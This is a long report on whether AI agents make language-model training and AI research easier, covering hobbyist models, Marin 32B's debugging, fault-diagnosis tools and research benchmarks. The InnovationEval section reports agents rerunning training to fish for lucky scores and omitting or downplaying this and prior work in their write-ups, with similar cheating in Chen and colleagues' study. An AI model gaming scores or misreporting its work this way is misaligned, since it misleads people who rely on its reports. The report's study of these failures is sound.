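字母榜 is much less impressed and concludes that the threshold for training a capable model has barely come down. A large company or a startup that has just raised money can afford ten million dollars, but almost no individual or small team can. Mirendil's staff are also exceptional, and not just any engineer could have directed the agents to this result. The publication says the real tests will be the larger models and whether other people can repeat the method.

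The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Mirendil lists judgement among the remaining limits, and judgement is what a beginner lacks. They differ mainly in whom they have in mind. The threshold has fallen a long way for an organisation that has the money and can recruit one good researcher but not fifty. That alone matters to anyone who hopes to control the technology through scarce know-how. Mirendil-Base offers little evidence either way about an organisation that has the money but no such researcher. Somebody with a few hundred dollars could not afford to train such a model, whatever their skill.

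### What individuals build for a thousand dollars or less

People with a few hundred dollars train language models, and some are much closer to beginners than Mirendil's researcher. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 340-million-parameter model trained only on texts written up to 1900. Constantin had seen another hobbyist's model of nineteenth-century London and wanted a Victorian chatbot. The project took about three months of daily work and cost about $80.

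Constantin could already program, but seems not to have trained a language model before. He calls the code "semi-vibe-coded". Vibe coding means letting an AI model write a program and accepting the result without much inspection. Constantin used whatever models were at hand to write code, but then checked every function until he understood it. He spent much of the time preparing the old texts, including trying complicated approaches that failed. He wanted to learn how the process worked, so he used assistants to help him acquire the skill rather than to avoid needing it.

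Vergnes had a stronger background. His site lists deep learning, computer vision and video understanding among his subjects. For little-lm, his $998 model, he built a framework in which a settings file specifies the whole run, so he could replace an optimizer or a dataset by changing one line. He credits ordinary software discipline like this for much of his progress. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, which combines a range of standard tests, compared with 0.257 for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 0.310 for a model of about the same cost from nanochat, the public project he drew on. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so little-lm is still far behind current models.

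In *artisan ai*, another hobbyist, foimonkey, describes training a base model called Wihtgar on about 36 billion tokens of text whose sources are all known. This took 26 hours on four H100s, which would cost about $400 at the price used above. The model writes coherent text, and after some further training it could draft freedom-of-information requests in foimonkey's style. Its maker had already built several smaller models.

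Even a cheap project can depend on a detail that is easy to miss. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* covers a small mixture-of-experts model and explains one such trap. A component called the router gives each expert a weight g and sends the token to the experts with the highest weights. The software then rescales the chosen weights so that they add up to one. If the router chooses only one expert, the rescaled weight is

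g / g = 1

whatever g was. Training then has almost no way to tell the router whether it chose well, so its choices remain as random as they were at the start. The solution was to train with two experts per token and use one when running the finished model. Nothing crashes if a beginner gets this wrong, and the loss may still fall, so the beginner might never suspect a problem. Now that someone has published the explanation, though, an assistant can pass it on.

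| Project | Parameters | Compute cost | Maker's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantin's vintage model | 340 million | About $80 | Programmer, apparently new to training language models |
| Vergnes's little-lm | 3.8 billion | $998 | Experience in machine learning |
| Mirendil-Base | 100 to 500 billion | Under $10 million | Researcher at a company of specialists |

Constantin's project comes closest to the case that matters for skill replacement, but it was small. He could test ideas on a gaming graphics card at home, and a failed run cost a few dollars. Mirendil's researcher could not learn by trial and error at full scale, because a wrong decision late in the main run might have wasted millions of dollars and left no time to start again.

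No public project so far seems to combine a large budget, capable agents and a person who has never trained a model. Lor may eventually lead to one. Mirendil is offering Lor to small teams in fields such as materials science and robotics, free while access is by invitation. MoveTheNeedle.news gives the example of a robotics team that wants a model to detect when a machine is drifting out of alignment. The engineers would decide what counts as an early warning and test it on the machine, while the agents would write the training code and run the experiments. Such a team would know its machines well but might know nothing about pretraining, so its results would be much better evidence of what beginners can do than Mirendil-Base is.

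## Marin 32B: diagnosing faults in a large distributed training run

A robotics team that had never pretrained a model would need help most when its run went wrong. Few companies publish how they handle such problems, but Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has released a detailed record of its 32-billion-parameter model, Marin 32B. The finished model took 6.4 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, six times as many operations as SmolLM3's main run. Partway through, the loss became unstable. The Marin team tried five fixes that didn't last before a sixth ended the problem, and found two more faults near the end of training.

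### Splitting a model across chips

Training Marin 32B takes about 512 gigabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. For most of the run, the team used 1,024 of Google's AI chips. Each chip has 32 gigabytes, so the team had to divide the model among many of them. There are several ways to do this, and teams usually combine them. The gradients in the table are the calculated changes to each parameter that would reduce the loss.

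| Method | How it divides the work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Copies of the model train on different text | The copies have to combine their gradients at every step |
| Tensor parallelism | Several chips share the arithmetic of each layer | Chips exchange partial results within every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Different chips hold different layers | Chips sit idle while they wait for other layers |
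| Context parallelism | Several chips share one long text | Chips exchange results so that distant words can affect each other |
| Expert parallelism | Different chips hold different experts | Tokens have to travel to the right expert and back |

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training Trinity Large, Arcee AI's 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. The team kept 16 copies of the model, each spread over 128 chips, and divided the experts among the eight chips in each server. A different model or network may need a different arrangement. In tests for *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026), small models ran most efficiently as whole copies, because heavier splitting made the chips spend more time communicating. Choices about how to divide a model also affect one another,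 and *LM-SimBench* (2026) offers simulations to compare them because full training runs cost too much.

Splitting a model across chips also creates new ways for training to fail. All the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, so one slow chip or cable holds up the rest. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 4,096 chips that never crashed but lost about 23,758 chip-hours, or 7% of the total, to such delays. At $3.80 per chip-hour, the lost time cost about $90,000. Chips also break. Trinity's new B300s had recurring faults until firmware updates reduced them, so the team kept spare servers ready and set an alarm to go off if three minutes passed without a completed step.

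Other faults damage the model without slowing training. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports many that engineers at Amazon found. When eight chips shared each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some parameters received eight times their proper gradient because the software combined the chips' results twice. In another case, the software stored parameters in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so most updates were too small to register. The loss looked normal even though 92% of the sampled parameters that should have changed in a step kept their old value.

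### The loss spikes

Marin's team reused the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model. For about 70,000 steps of roughly 33 million tokens each, training went mostly as expected, but the loss spiked more often than it had with the smaller model, though it usually recovered quickly. Outsiders could follow the run and gave conflicting advice. Some thought the run was doomed, while others found the spikes acceptable.

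The team first lowered the limit on the gradient's norm, or overall size, from 1.0 to 0.2 at step 56,400. The software scaled down any gradient above this limit. Normal gradients in the logs were around 0.2, and much larger ones often came just before a spike. The spikes continued after the change. The optimizer's updates also grew before the gradients did, so at about step 72,200 the team began to scale down any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average. It also added a rule that skipped unusually large updates altogether. These measures made the spikes milder but did not eliminate them. The team also accidentally switched off the limit on updates for several thousand steps after about step 74,000, which may have made the problem worse.

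At step 80,000, spikes began that none of these measures prevented. The team kept the model as it was at that step and tested whether the fault lay in the optimizer, which stores averages of past gradients. Rebuilding these averages stabilized training for a few thousand steps, but the spikes returned, which suggested that the cause was in the model itself. Next the team switched the optimizer to Muon without changing the parameters. The spikes came back slightly later, and eventually the loss began to climb. This test provided weaker evidence because nobody had tuned Muon for the run.

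The sixth remedy changed the architecture. In a model's attention layers, each token has a list of numbers called a query, q, and the model compares it with a similar list, the key k, for each earlier token to decide which ones matter:

score = (q · k) / √d

Here d is the number of values in each query or key. If queries and keys grow during training, the scores grow with them, and small changes to the parameters can then have large effects. QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a length of √d before the comparison. The magnitude of q · k cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, which is now d, so the score stays between −√d and √d. In Marin 32B, d is 128, so the range is about −11.3 to 11.3 before any learned scaling.

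The team added QK-Norm to the saved model and restarted training with small updates, which it increased over 1,000 steps. The loss was higher at first because the model had learned without this rescaling, but it recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared.

| Remedy | Advice the team could use | What the team had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter limit on gradients | Standard practice is to have a limit | The new limit, from its own logs |
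| Limit on updates | None mentioned | That large updates were an earlier warning sign |
| Skipping large updates | A tip from the researcher Luca Soldaini, and code from OLMo | Whether to add the rule partway through |
| Rebuilding the optimizer's records | None mentioned | That the saved model was worth rescuing |
| Muon | Published research, some of it the team's own | How large to make the updates, and when to give up |
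| QK-Norm | Reports from the OLMo team and Google DeepMind | That the architecture was at fault |

The fix had therefore been published before the run began. The team had considered QK-Norm at the start but left it out because its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable without it. Meta had apparently also trained much larger Llama 3 models without it. Marin now calls this decision hubris. The team was misled by its experience with earlier runs, and a beginner who copied a recipe with QK-Norm would have avoided the problem.

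Once the spikes began, though, a beginner would have struggled. The published reports didn't show whether this model needed QK-Norm, and outside advice ranged from despairing to reassuring. Even an experienced team trained on about 0.8 trillion tokens between its first remedy and the one that worked. The team eventually abandoned a failing approach, which the agents studied by Lim and colleagues rarely did. It also found a way to keep the parameters it had already trained, whereas Hugging Face had to discard a trillion tokens of training on SmolLM3.

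### Two faults in the data

At step 160,000 the team began the cooldown, a final phase in which the updates shrink and the data contains more high-quality text. Near step 190,000 the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on separate test text did not change. This suggests that the training data caused the shift, since a damaged model would do worse on both.

The software had been choosing the order of the training text with a simple formula:

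p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

N is the number of items, and a and b are fixed numbers. With a suitable a, the formula visits every item exactly once, but if a is small compared with N, it hardly mixes them. For example, with a million items and a = 7, the first thousand items visited come from a stretch of only 7,000 and might all be from the same source. The team switched to a Feistel shuffle, which splits each item's number into two halves and scrambles them several times. This shuffle also visits every item once, but in a far less regular order.

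Another problem showed up in the model's mathematics scores. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model. The team discovered that the model had been trained on the test's questions. That usually raises a score, but the copies in the training data lacked the calculation tags included in the standard version of the test, and the tags seem to have disrupted the model's answers. The team had already changed its software to leave out the file with the questions, but an older copy of the dataset was still on the cluster.

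The team reran the cooldown with the new shuffle and different mathematics data. The discarded cooldown had used 1.07 trillion tokens, which for a model of this size takes about as much computation as SmolLM3's entire main run. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, and the score for short Python functions from 29.3% to 42.7%. The finished model averaged 65.2% across 19 tests, compared with 63.2% for OLMo 2 32B, until then the best base model with fully public data and code.

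### Similar faults in later runs

Some of these lessons have since become routine. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a trillion-parameter model trained on about 8,000 chips, lists QK-Norm among the standard components of the model's design. Trinity Large also has QK-Norm. An agent that copies either recipe will include QK-Norm, whether or not it has information about Marin's spikes.

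Marin has also changed its software to avoid repeating its own mistakes. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, explains that the project now compares its entire collection with benchmark questions and deletes any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a question. For a recent large training run, this removed 13.66 billion tokens. Held warns that even a dataset's "train" portion can contain another benchmark's test questions.

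Trinity's main problem was different. Its first few runs looked healthy, but then the router began to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. The team tracked this with a measure called MaxVio:

MaxVio = (largest expert's load − average load) / average load

MaxVio is 2 when the busiest expert has three times its fair share. It stayed steady before climbing suddenly, and the loss stopped improving. The team made smaller updates, stopped shrinking certain parameters and adjusted a constant that guards against numerical errors. Each change helped for a time, but then the imbalance returned.

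With little time left, the team made six changes at once. It introduced a new method of balancing the experts, added a small penalty for uneven expert use within a sequence, replaced 8-bit arithmetic with 16-bit in much of the model, and doubled the number of initial layers without experts from three to six. It also stopped tokens from drawing on unrelated documents in the same training sequence. The last change was z-loss, a small penalty that keeps the model's raw scores for the next token from growing too large. The next run was stable, but the team had no time to test the changes separately, so nobody knows which ones mattered. The report's summary mentions that all three Trinity models completed training without loss spikes, but only the discussion near the end describes the earlier failures.

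Using the z-loss penalty took judgement, even with written advice. The team had planned a weight of 10⁻⁴, but a bug set it to zero. When the scores kept growing, the engineers followed an example from Marin and added the penalty partway through training. Larger weights destabilised the model, so they had to cut the weight to 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the planned value.

Advice on balancing experts also depends on the circumstances. The Trinity team designed a new method partly because they suspected that the standard one, which always adjusts by the same amount, could never settle. Microsoft AI found that the choice of method mattered much less than whether the software counted each expert's tokens across all the chips.

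Data order also caused trouble for Trinity. Its software could feed long documents into many consecutive batches, so before the last phase of pretraining the team added a buffer that draws text at random from thousands of documents. The loss then varied 2.4 times less from step to step, though the data mixture had changed at the same time. The SmolLM3 engineers had a similar problem with long files. All three teams published what they did, and an assistant can now suggest checking the data order to anyone with a jumpy loss curve.

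### What assistants can diagnose

No public benchmark seems to test agents on faults in training runs with thousands of chips, partly because such faults are hard to reproduce. *DDBench* (2026) notes that code-repair benchmarks depend on tests that run the same way every time in a sandbox, which rules out bugs that appear only on several machines.

The closest evidence comes from Amazon, where Wen and colleagues had an agent run a system of checks called Plumbline on five recent open-weight models and three training frameworks in September and October 2026. The agent chooses what to test, proposes explanations and looks for the test that could rule out each one with the fewest resources. Fixed rules determine whether a result passes, a second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer approves the plan and confirms every problem.

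They found 61 problems, and the agent traced 50 of them to the code responsible. Thirty-two of the 61 were silent, meaning that training continued with a falling loss and no error message. At least 16 of these were in runs that had passed the checks on whole runs. In one case, the software had swapped the rows and columns of a table of parameters in all 32 experts in each layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The table was square, so the swap did not change its shape. The loss still fell during training, but it began at 17.08 instead of 1.48. Guessing at random among the model's roughly 200,000 tokens would have given a lower starting loss of about 12.2 (ln 200,000). The agent found the mistake by reading the code.

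Another run, on eight servers, ran out of memory and stopped. The log did not show which operation was responsible. The agent reproduced the error on one server in about three minutes and traced it to a calculation whose memory use grew much faster than the length of the text. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which engineers on another company's platform took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose each difficult failure. They give no average for their own system, so it is hard to tell how much time the agent saved.

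Plumbline shows that agents can do a lot of this diagnosis when specialists have designed the checks, but not how well they would do with only a beginner supervising them. Its largest runs used just 16 servers, or 128 chips, and most tests lasted at most a few hundred steps, while Marin's worst spikes came after 80,000 steps.

Agents have had mixed results diagnosing faults in smaller or different systems. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 42 small neural networks in which another agent had planted two or three bugs. The agents had 25 minutes per network and did not know it had been tampered with. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, the next best model 49%, and most of the others between 10% and 38%. The agents usually located the bugs but often undid a correct repair because the score had not yet improved. Fixing any one bug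 recovered less than 20% of the loss, so an agent had to keep a repair that seemed to do little while it looked for the other bugs. Fixing a fault with several causes, as Trinity's may have had, would require the same approach.

*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems, none of them specifically about model training. Agents tested on these bugs often followed one explanation without considering others. *SREGym* (2026) tests agents on failures in running systems. One agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 51.5% or 61.5% of the problems, depending on whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances. Those disturbances matter because a large cluster always has some minor fault. Sonnet 4.6 is now an old model, and newer ones would probably do better.

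Agents can also help choose how to split a model across chips. In *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026), two Claude models propose up to 25 arrangements per round for up to four rounds, and the system evaluates them using measurements on real chips. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) gives its agent rules of thumb from engineers, such as keeping tensor parallelism within one server. These rules are relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and they fit in a prompt.

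On the largest clusters, ordinary software already does part of the diagnosis. When one chip stalls, thousands of others wait for it, and they all look equally stuck. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that works out which chips are waiting for which and finds the one holding up the job in under five seconds, even with 32,000 chips. Tencent's ARGUS, which ran for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 chips, narrows the source of a slowdown to a few candidates for engineers to examine.

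OpenAI's team also used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to "debug its own training", according to a company statement quoted by Dataconomy. The phrase could cover anything from fixing crashes to working out why a model had stopped improving.

Similar tools are available to outsiders. AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* describes an agent that reads a job's log, classifies the failure and passes it on for closer analysis. Twinkle's *Auto Research* documents a monitor that sends the state of a run to a language model every 30 seconds. SkillsMP's *babysit-job* reproduces a set of Marin's instructions for an agent to watch a job and recover it if it fails. None of these pages shows how often the agents succeed.

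### Will the skill stay scarce?

New architectures keep producing new faults. Of Amazon's 61 problems, 28 were in model-specific parts, such as an unusual form of attention, and few people had trained those models before. People who copy an older, well-tested design should meet fewer unexpected faults and find more written about them. Skill at diagnosing faults is therefore likely to stay scarce longer at the frontier than among people trying to catch up.

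The time and compute needed for experiments are a harder obstacle. Amazon's agent could reproduce a memory error on a single server, but nothing in Marin's smaller model or its short 70-billion-parameter trial indicated that the spikes would occur. If a fault appears only after trillions of tokens, neither an agent nor a person can try ten remedies and compare the results. An agent can draw on other people's experience, but some of that experience is ambiguous, such as Trinity's six simultaneous changes.

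Most of the relevant experience is also private. The leading companies have logs from many large runs but publish little about the failures, and an outsider's assistant cannot read those logs. But if a company trains its agents on the logs and sells access to the agents, some of the skill could reach customers who never see the logs.

The work suits AI assistants in several ways. Logs and loss curves are text and numbers, an agent can check them every 30 seconds for months, and many faults recur. After each diagnosis, Amazon's engineers propose a check that would catch the same problem next time, so an agent needs to diagnose it only once. They plan to release Plumbline publicly, which would give other teams the checks.

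Marin's team still relied on people for advice about the loss spikes. It thanks six by name, and many others who helped privately. Collins's laser builders similarly depended on visits and telephone calls. A group that wanted to keep its training run secret could not ask so widely, so it would have more need of an assistant that could replace these advisers.

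## InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations: finding methods that are not in print

Leading AI companies do not publish everything they know about training. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". An assistant that has learned only from public text cannot pass on unpublished methods, but an agent might rediscover them by experiment.

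Outsiders cannot test this directly, because they would need to know the secrets to mark the answers. Two groups of researchers instead took research that people had finished but the agents' models had never seen, and checked whether the agents could do as well.

### Rediscovering a training technique

Epoch AI built its test, InnovationEval, around a technique published in January 2026. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call it Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, and it is a form of reinforcement learning. Ordinarily, when a model practises programming, it writes a program and gets one mark for whether the program works. The mark doesn't show which of several hundred tokens caused a failure. But the computer often prints an error message too, and SDPO makes use of it. The same model looks at its failed attempt again, this time with the error message, and the training software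 compares how likely each token now seems:

signal = ln [ p(token, given the question, the message and the text so far) / p(token, given the question and the text so far) ]

Suppose the model gave a division sign a probability of 0.6 when it wrote the program, and a divide-by-zero error message lowers this to 0.2. The signal is ln(0.2 / 0.6), or about −1.1, so training makes the division sign less likely at that point. Tokens unrelated to the error keep roughly the same probability, so their signal is near zero. The model serves as its own teacher, so the method does not need a stronger one.

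Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each, nearly eight times PreTrainBench's allowance, and no internet access. Each had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. The measure of success was the share of SDPO's improvement that the agent's technique achieved:

share = (agent's score − existing method's score) / (SDPO's score − existing method's score)

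Owen found that, on a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35%, but it also made training much slower. It achieved 15% when compared with SDPO after similar training times, excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even this small improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol already knew.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch AI tested them anyway and gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

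| Agent's model | Access to the SDPO paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's improvement |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably in its training data | Best score of all, from a partial copy of SDPO, but below the original |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably in its training data | Tried SDPO, then dropped it after several poor experiments |
| Claude Fable 5 | Supplied by Epoch AI | Below the original |

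For anyone trying to catch up, the last three rows matter more than the first two. These agents fell short even though they did not have to discover anything. Collins's laser builders had the same trouble working from published articles. However, Hübotter and colleagues have also released their code. An agent without internet access could not download it, but a newcomer normally could, and could then start from a program that already runs.

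### How the agents described their results

Both original agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best score. Scores vary by chance, so this makes even a useless method look good. If a method's score typically varies by one point from run to run (one standard deviation), the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its average. Both agents understood this, according to the records. Fable 5 noted that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol did not mention its own at all.

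The write-ups also described the new techniques at length, even though the techniques did very little, and the write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. GPT-6 Astra never mentioned SDPO, even though it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen leaves open whether the agents were cheating on purpose, confused or just inconsistent.

Epoch AI's researchers caught all of this because they knew what to look for and checked every result. A beginner would have had a well-written report claiming a new technique and a higher score. They could guard against this trick by requiring several fresh runs of the final method and averaging the results, as the NanoGPT speedrun does, but they would need to know to ask for that.

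### Two unpublished papers

InnovationEval gave the agents a number to improve. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave them no such number in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which uses a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors review what the agent writes.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The question from the first paper was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The question from the second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables, such as TabPFN, is receiving data unlike the data it was meant for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for renting chips, and full internet access. The researchers who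 wrote the papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of chip-hours. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agents caught every case. People had to patch one bug in the scaffold. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would hit errors they couldn't resolve.

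The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five failures:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what counts as good research | The agents rejected promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
| Uncreative responses to problems | They answered criticism by adding caveats and claiming less |
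| Failure to backtrack | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, and did not try a new one in the 100 or so that remained |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, though their papers were below their own standard |
| Drifting from instructions | The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five; both papers were over the page limit |

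The TabPFN agent tried a few signals inside the model, and none worked. From this, it argued that no signal inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap".

A second model made similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the TabPFN question in OpenAI's own scaffold, spent almost all of the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset to test on, which was an improvement, but it had explored so many ideas that it could not afford to test the best one properly.

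The comparison is harsh, because the agents had six days, while the original authors took months and used far more chip time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents did not use all the time they had and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two members of the team acknowledge in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself, and that this could influence the work. They published most of the records and recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Reviewers with other views might have been kinder about the writing, but six failed attempts are not enough to support a claim that no detector can work.

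### Can models tell good research from bad?

Each agent could ask a second copy of the model to review its draft. Over fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. As in Lim and colleagues' experiments, the agents did not act on the most important advice. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

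In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, asked experienced researchers to score them, and kept 92 pairs with a clear difference in quality. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

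The 60% is not much better than guessing either. It is about 55 correct answers out of 92, and a model choosing at random would do that well roughly once in 25 attempts. Several models took the test, so the best of them could have reached 60% partly by luck.

The human judgements are also an uncertain standard. Researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly felt judgements, and to 77% when the difference in score was large. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so TASTE measures whether models share the taste of experienced researchers, which is an uncertain guide to which research would succeed. The experts' disagreement suggests that research taste is hard to write down and that an assistant would struggle to learn it from text.

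### Where agents beat experienced researchers

When the problem has a good test, agents can do much better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to train out of small open-weight models. These included flattery, deception and making claims that a source does not support. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the result with the other agents.

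Each problem had three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed. They then combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes half the distance on two tests and none on a third, its combined score is

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0)^(1/3) = 0

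This forces an agent to improve its score on every test. The agents never saw the test questions. On all ten problems, the improvement carried over to another test that the agents didn't know about.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that began with a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

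The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 they tried, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest. With the same test results, the researchers would surely have improved their methods too. But each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, and few people could try 150 methods in two days.

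The agents' methods were mostly variations on published ones. On the flattery problem, 98% of the methods extended a published approach by training the model on its own answers with the flattery removed. But on two problems, the agents switched from fine-tuning to training on preferred and rejected answers when this worked better. They changed approach more readily than the agents in Lim and colleagues' study, perhaps because each attempt began in a fresh session with a short record of earlier results. That would fit the suggestion that a long history distracts agents from the larger question.

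Chen and colleagues also came close to testing whether an agent can reproduce a company's private work. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's training in good behaviour. In about 60 hours, and without Anthropic's recipe, Sonnet 5 produced roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%. That was most of the way to the 72% scored by the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full process. The agent optimized for that audit, which covers only the ten problems, so it may have missed much of what Anthropic's process achieves.

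Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, as agents also did in InnovationEval.

### Tasks with and without a score

METR's update of November 2026 shows a similar divide across a wider range of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR evaluated public models on skills that could speed up AI research. METR rates a task by how long it takes people, then finds the longest tasks that models can complete. In its earlier results, this length doubled every four months. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But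 when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Part of the reason is how developers train models. With reinforcement learning, a model can practise on huge numbers of problems if a program can mark the answers, as in coding and mathematics. No program can mark a choice of research direction, and the results of that choice may take months to arrive.

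Scores that take little compute also help while an agent is working. Chen and colleagues' agents could succeed even if most of their ideas were mediocre, because 150 half-hour attempts use only 75 chip-hours and the tests identify the good ones. In the shadow evaluations, an agent had to decide for itself whether an experiment had settled anything, and nothing corrected it when it was wrong.

A score is not enough by itself, though. InnovationEval's agents had a score and about forty times as much chip time, yet they achieved little. The main difference was probably the starting point. Chen and colleagues measured progress from small models as released, which variations on known methods could still improve a good deal, while InnovationEval's agents had to beat an already strong training method. This fits El Assadi and colleagues' conclusion that the room left for improvement matters most.

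FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, hides the score from the agents it tests. They get an open machine learning problem and 12 hours with H100 chips, and have to invent their own way of measuring progress before a hidden test scores the result. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that none of the five models reached the highest level on any of the 25 problems. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average of 0.523. Some of the problems would be hard even with a visible score. For example, an expert might well make no progress in 12 hours on pretraining a language model without backpropagation, the calculation that nearly all training uses to work out how to adjust each parameter.

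In FrontierCS 2, by contrast, agents start with most of the structure in place. Researchers at Berkeley took the code from 48 published computer science papers, deleted the part containing each paper's main contribution, and asked agents to write something better. With five hours per task and no internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the published code on 28 of the 48 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). The surrounding code shows an agent where the missing idea belongs and what it has to accomplish, and models may also remember some of the papers. Even so, the result is much better than InnovationEval's, though it comes from a newer model.

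A result from Meta suggests that agents are not yet expert at the routine parts. Its Mini-Frontier-Lab divides the work of an AI laboratory into 29 tasks, from pretraining a model to serving a finished assistant. According to Faisal (2026), in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab*, Fable 5.2, again the best agent, met the standard of a human expert in 3.4% of its attempts. All the agents together met it in five of 464 attempts. PostTrainBench requires agents to improve a model, which is much easier than matching an expert at each step. However, a person who only wants a decent model may not need expert work at every step.

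### Small samples and old models

The evidence that agents fail to discover unpublished methods comes from very few cases. InnovationEval used one technique, and others might have been easier to find. The shadow evaluations used two papers. Beforehand, the collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. If that forecast was right and the two papers were independent, the chance of two rejections was 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so two rejections are no reason to abandon the forecast. The records are more informative than the number of rejections because they show that the agents were nowhere near succeeding and failed in similar ways each time.

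Newer models have also replaced Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Owen expects scores on InnovationEval to be far higher than they would have been a year earlier. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the underlying model may be more capable than its failure to find anything suggests.

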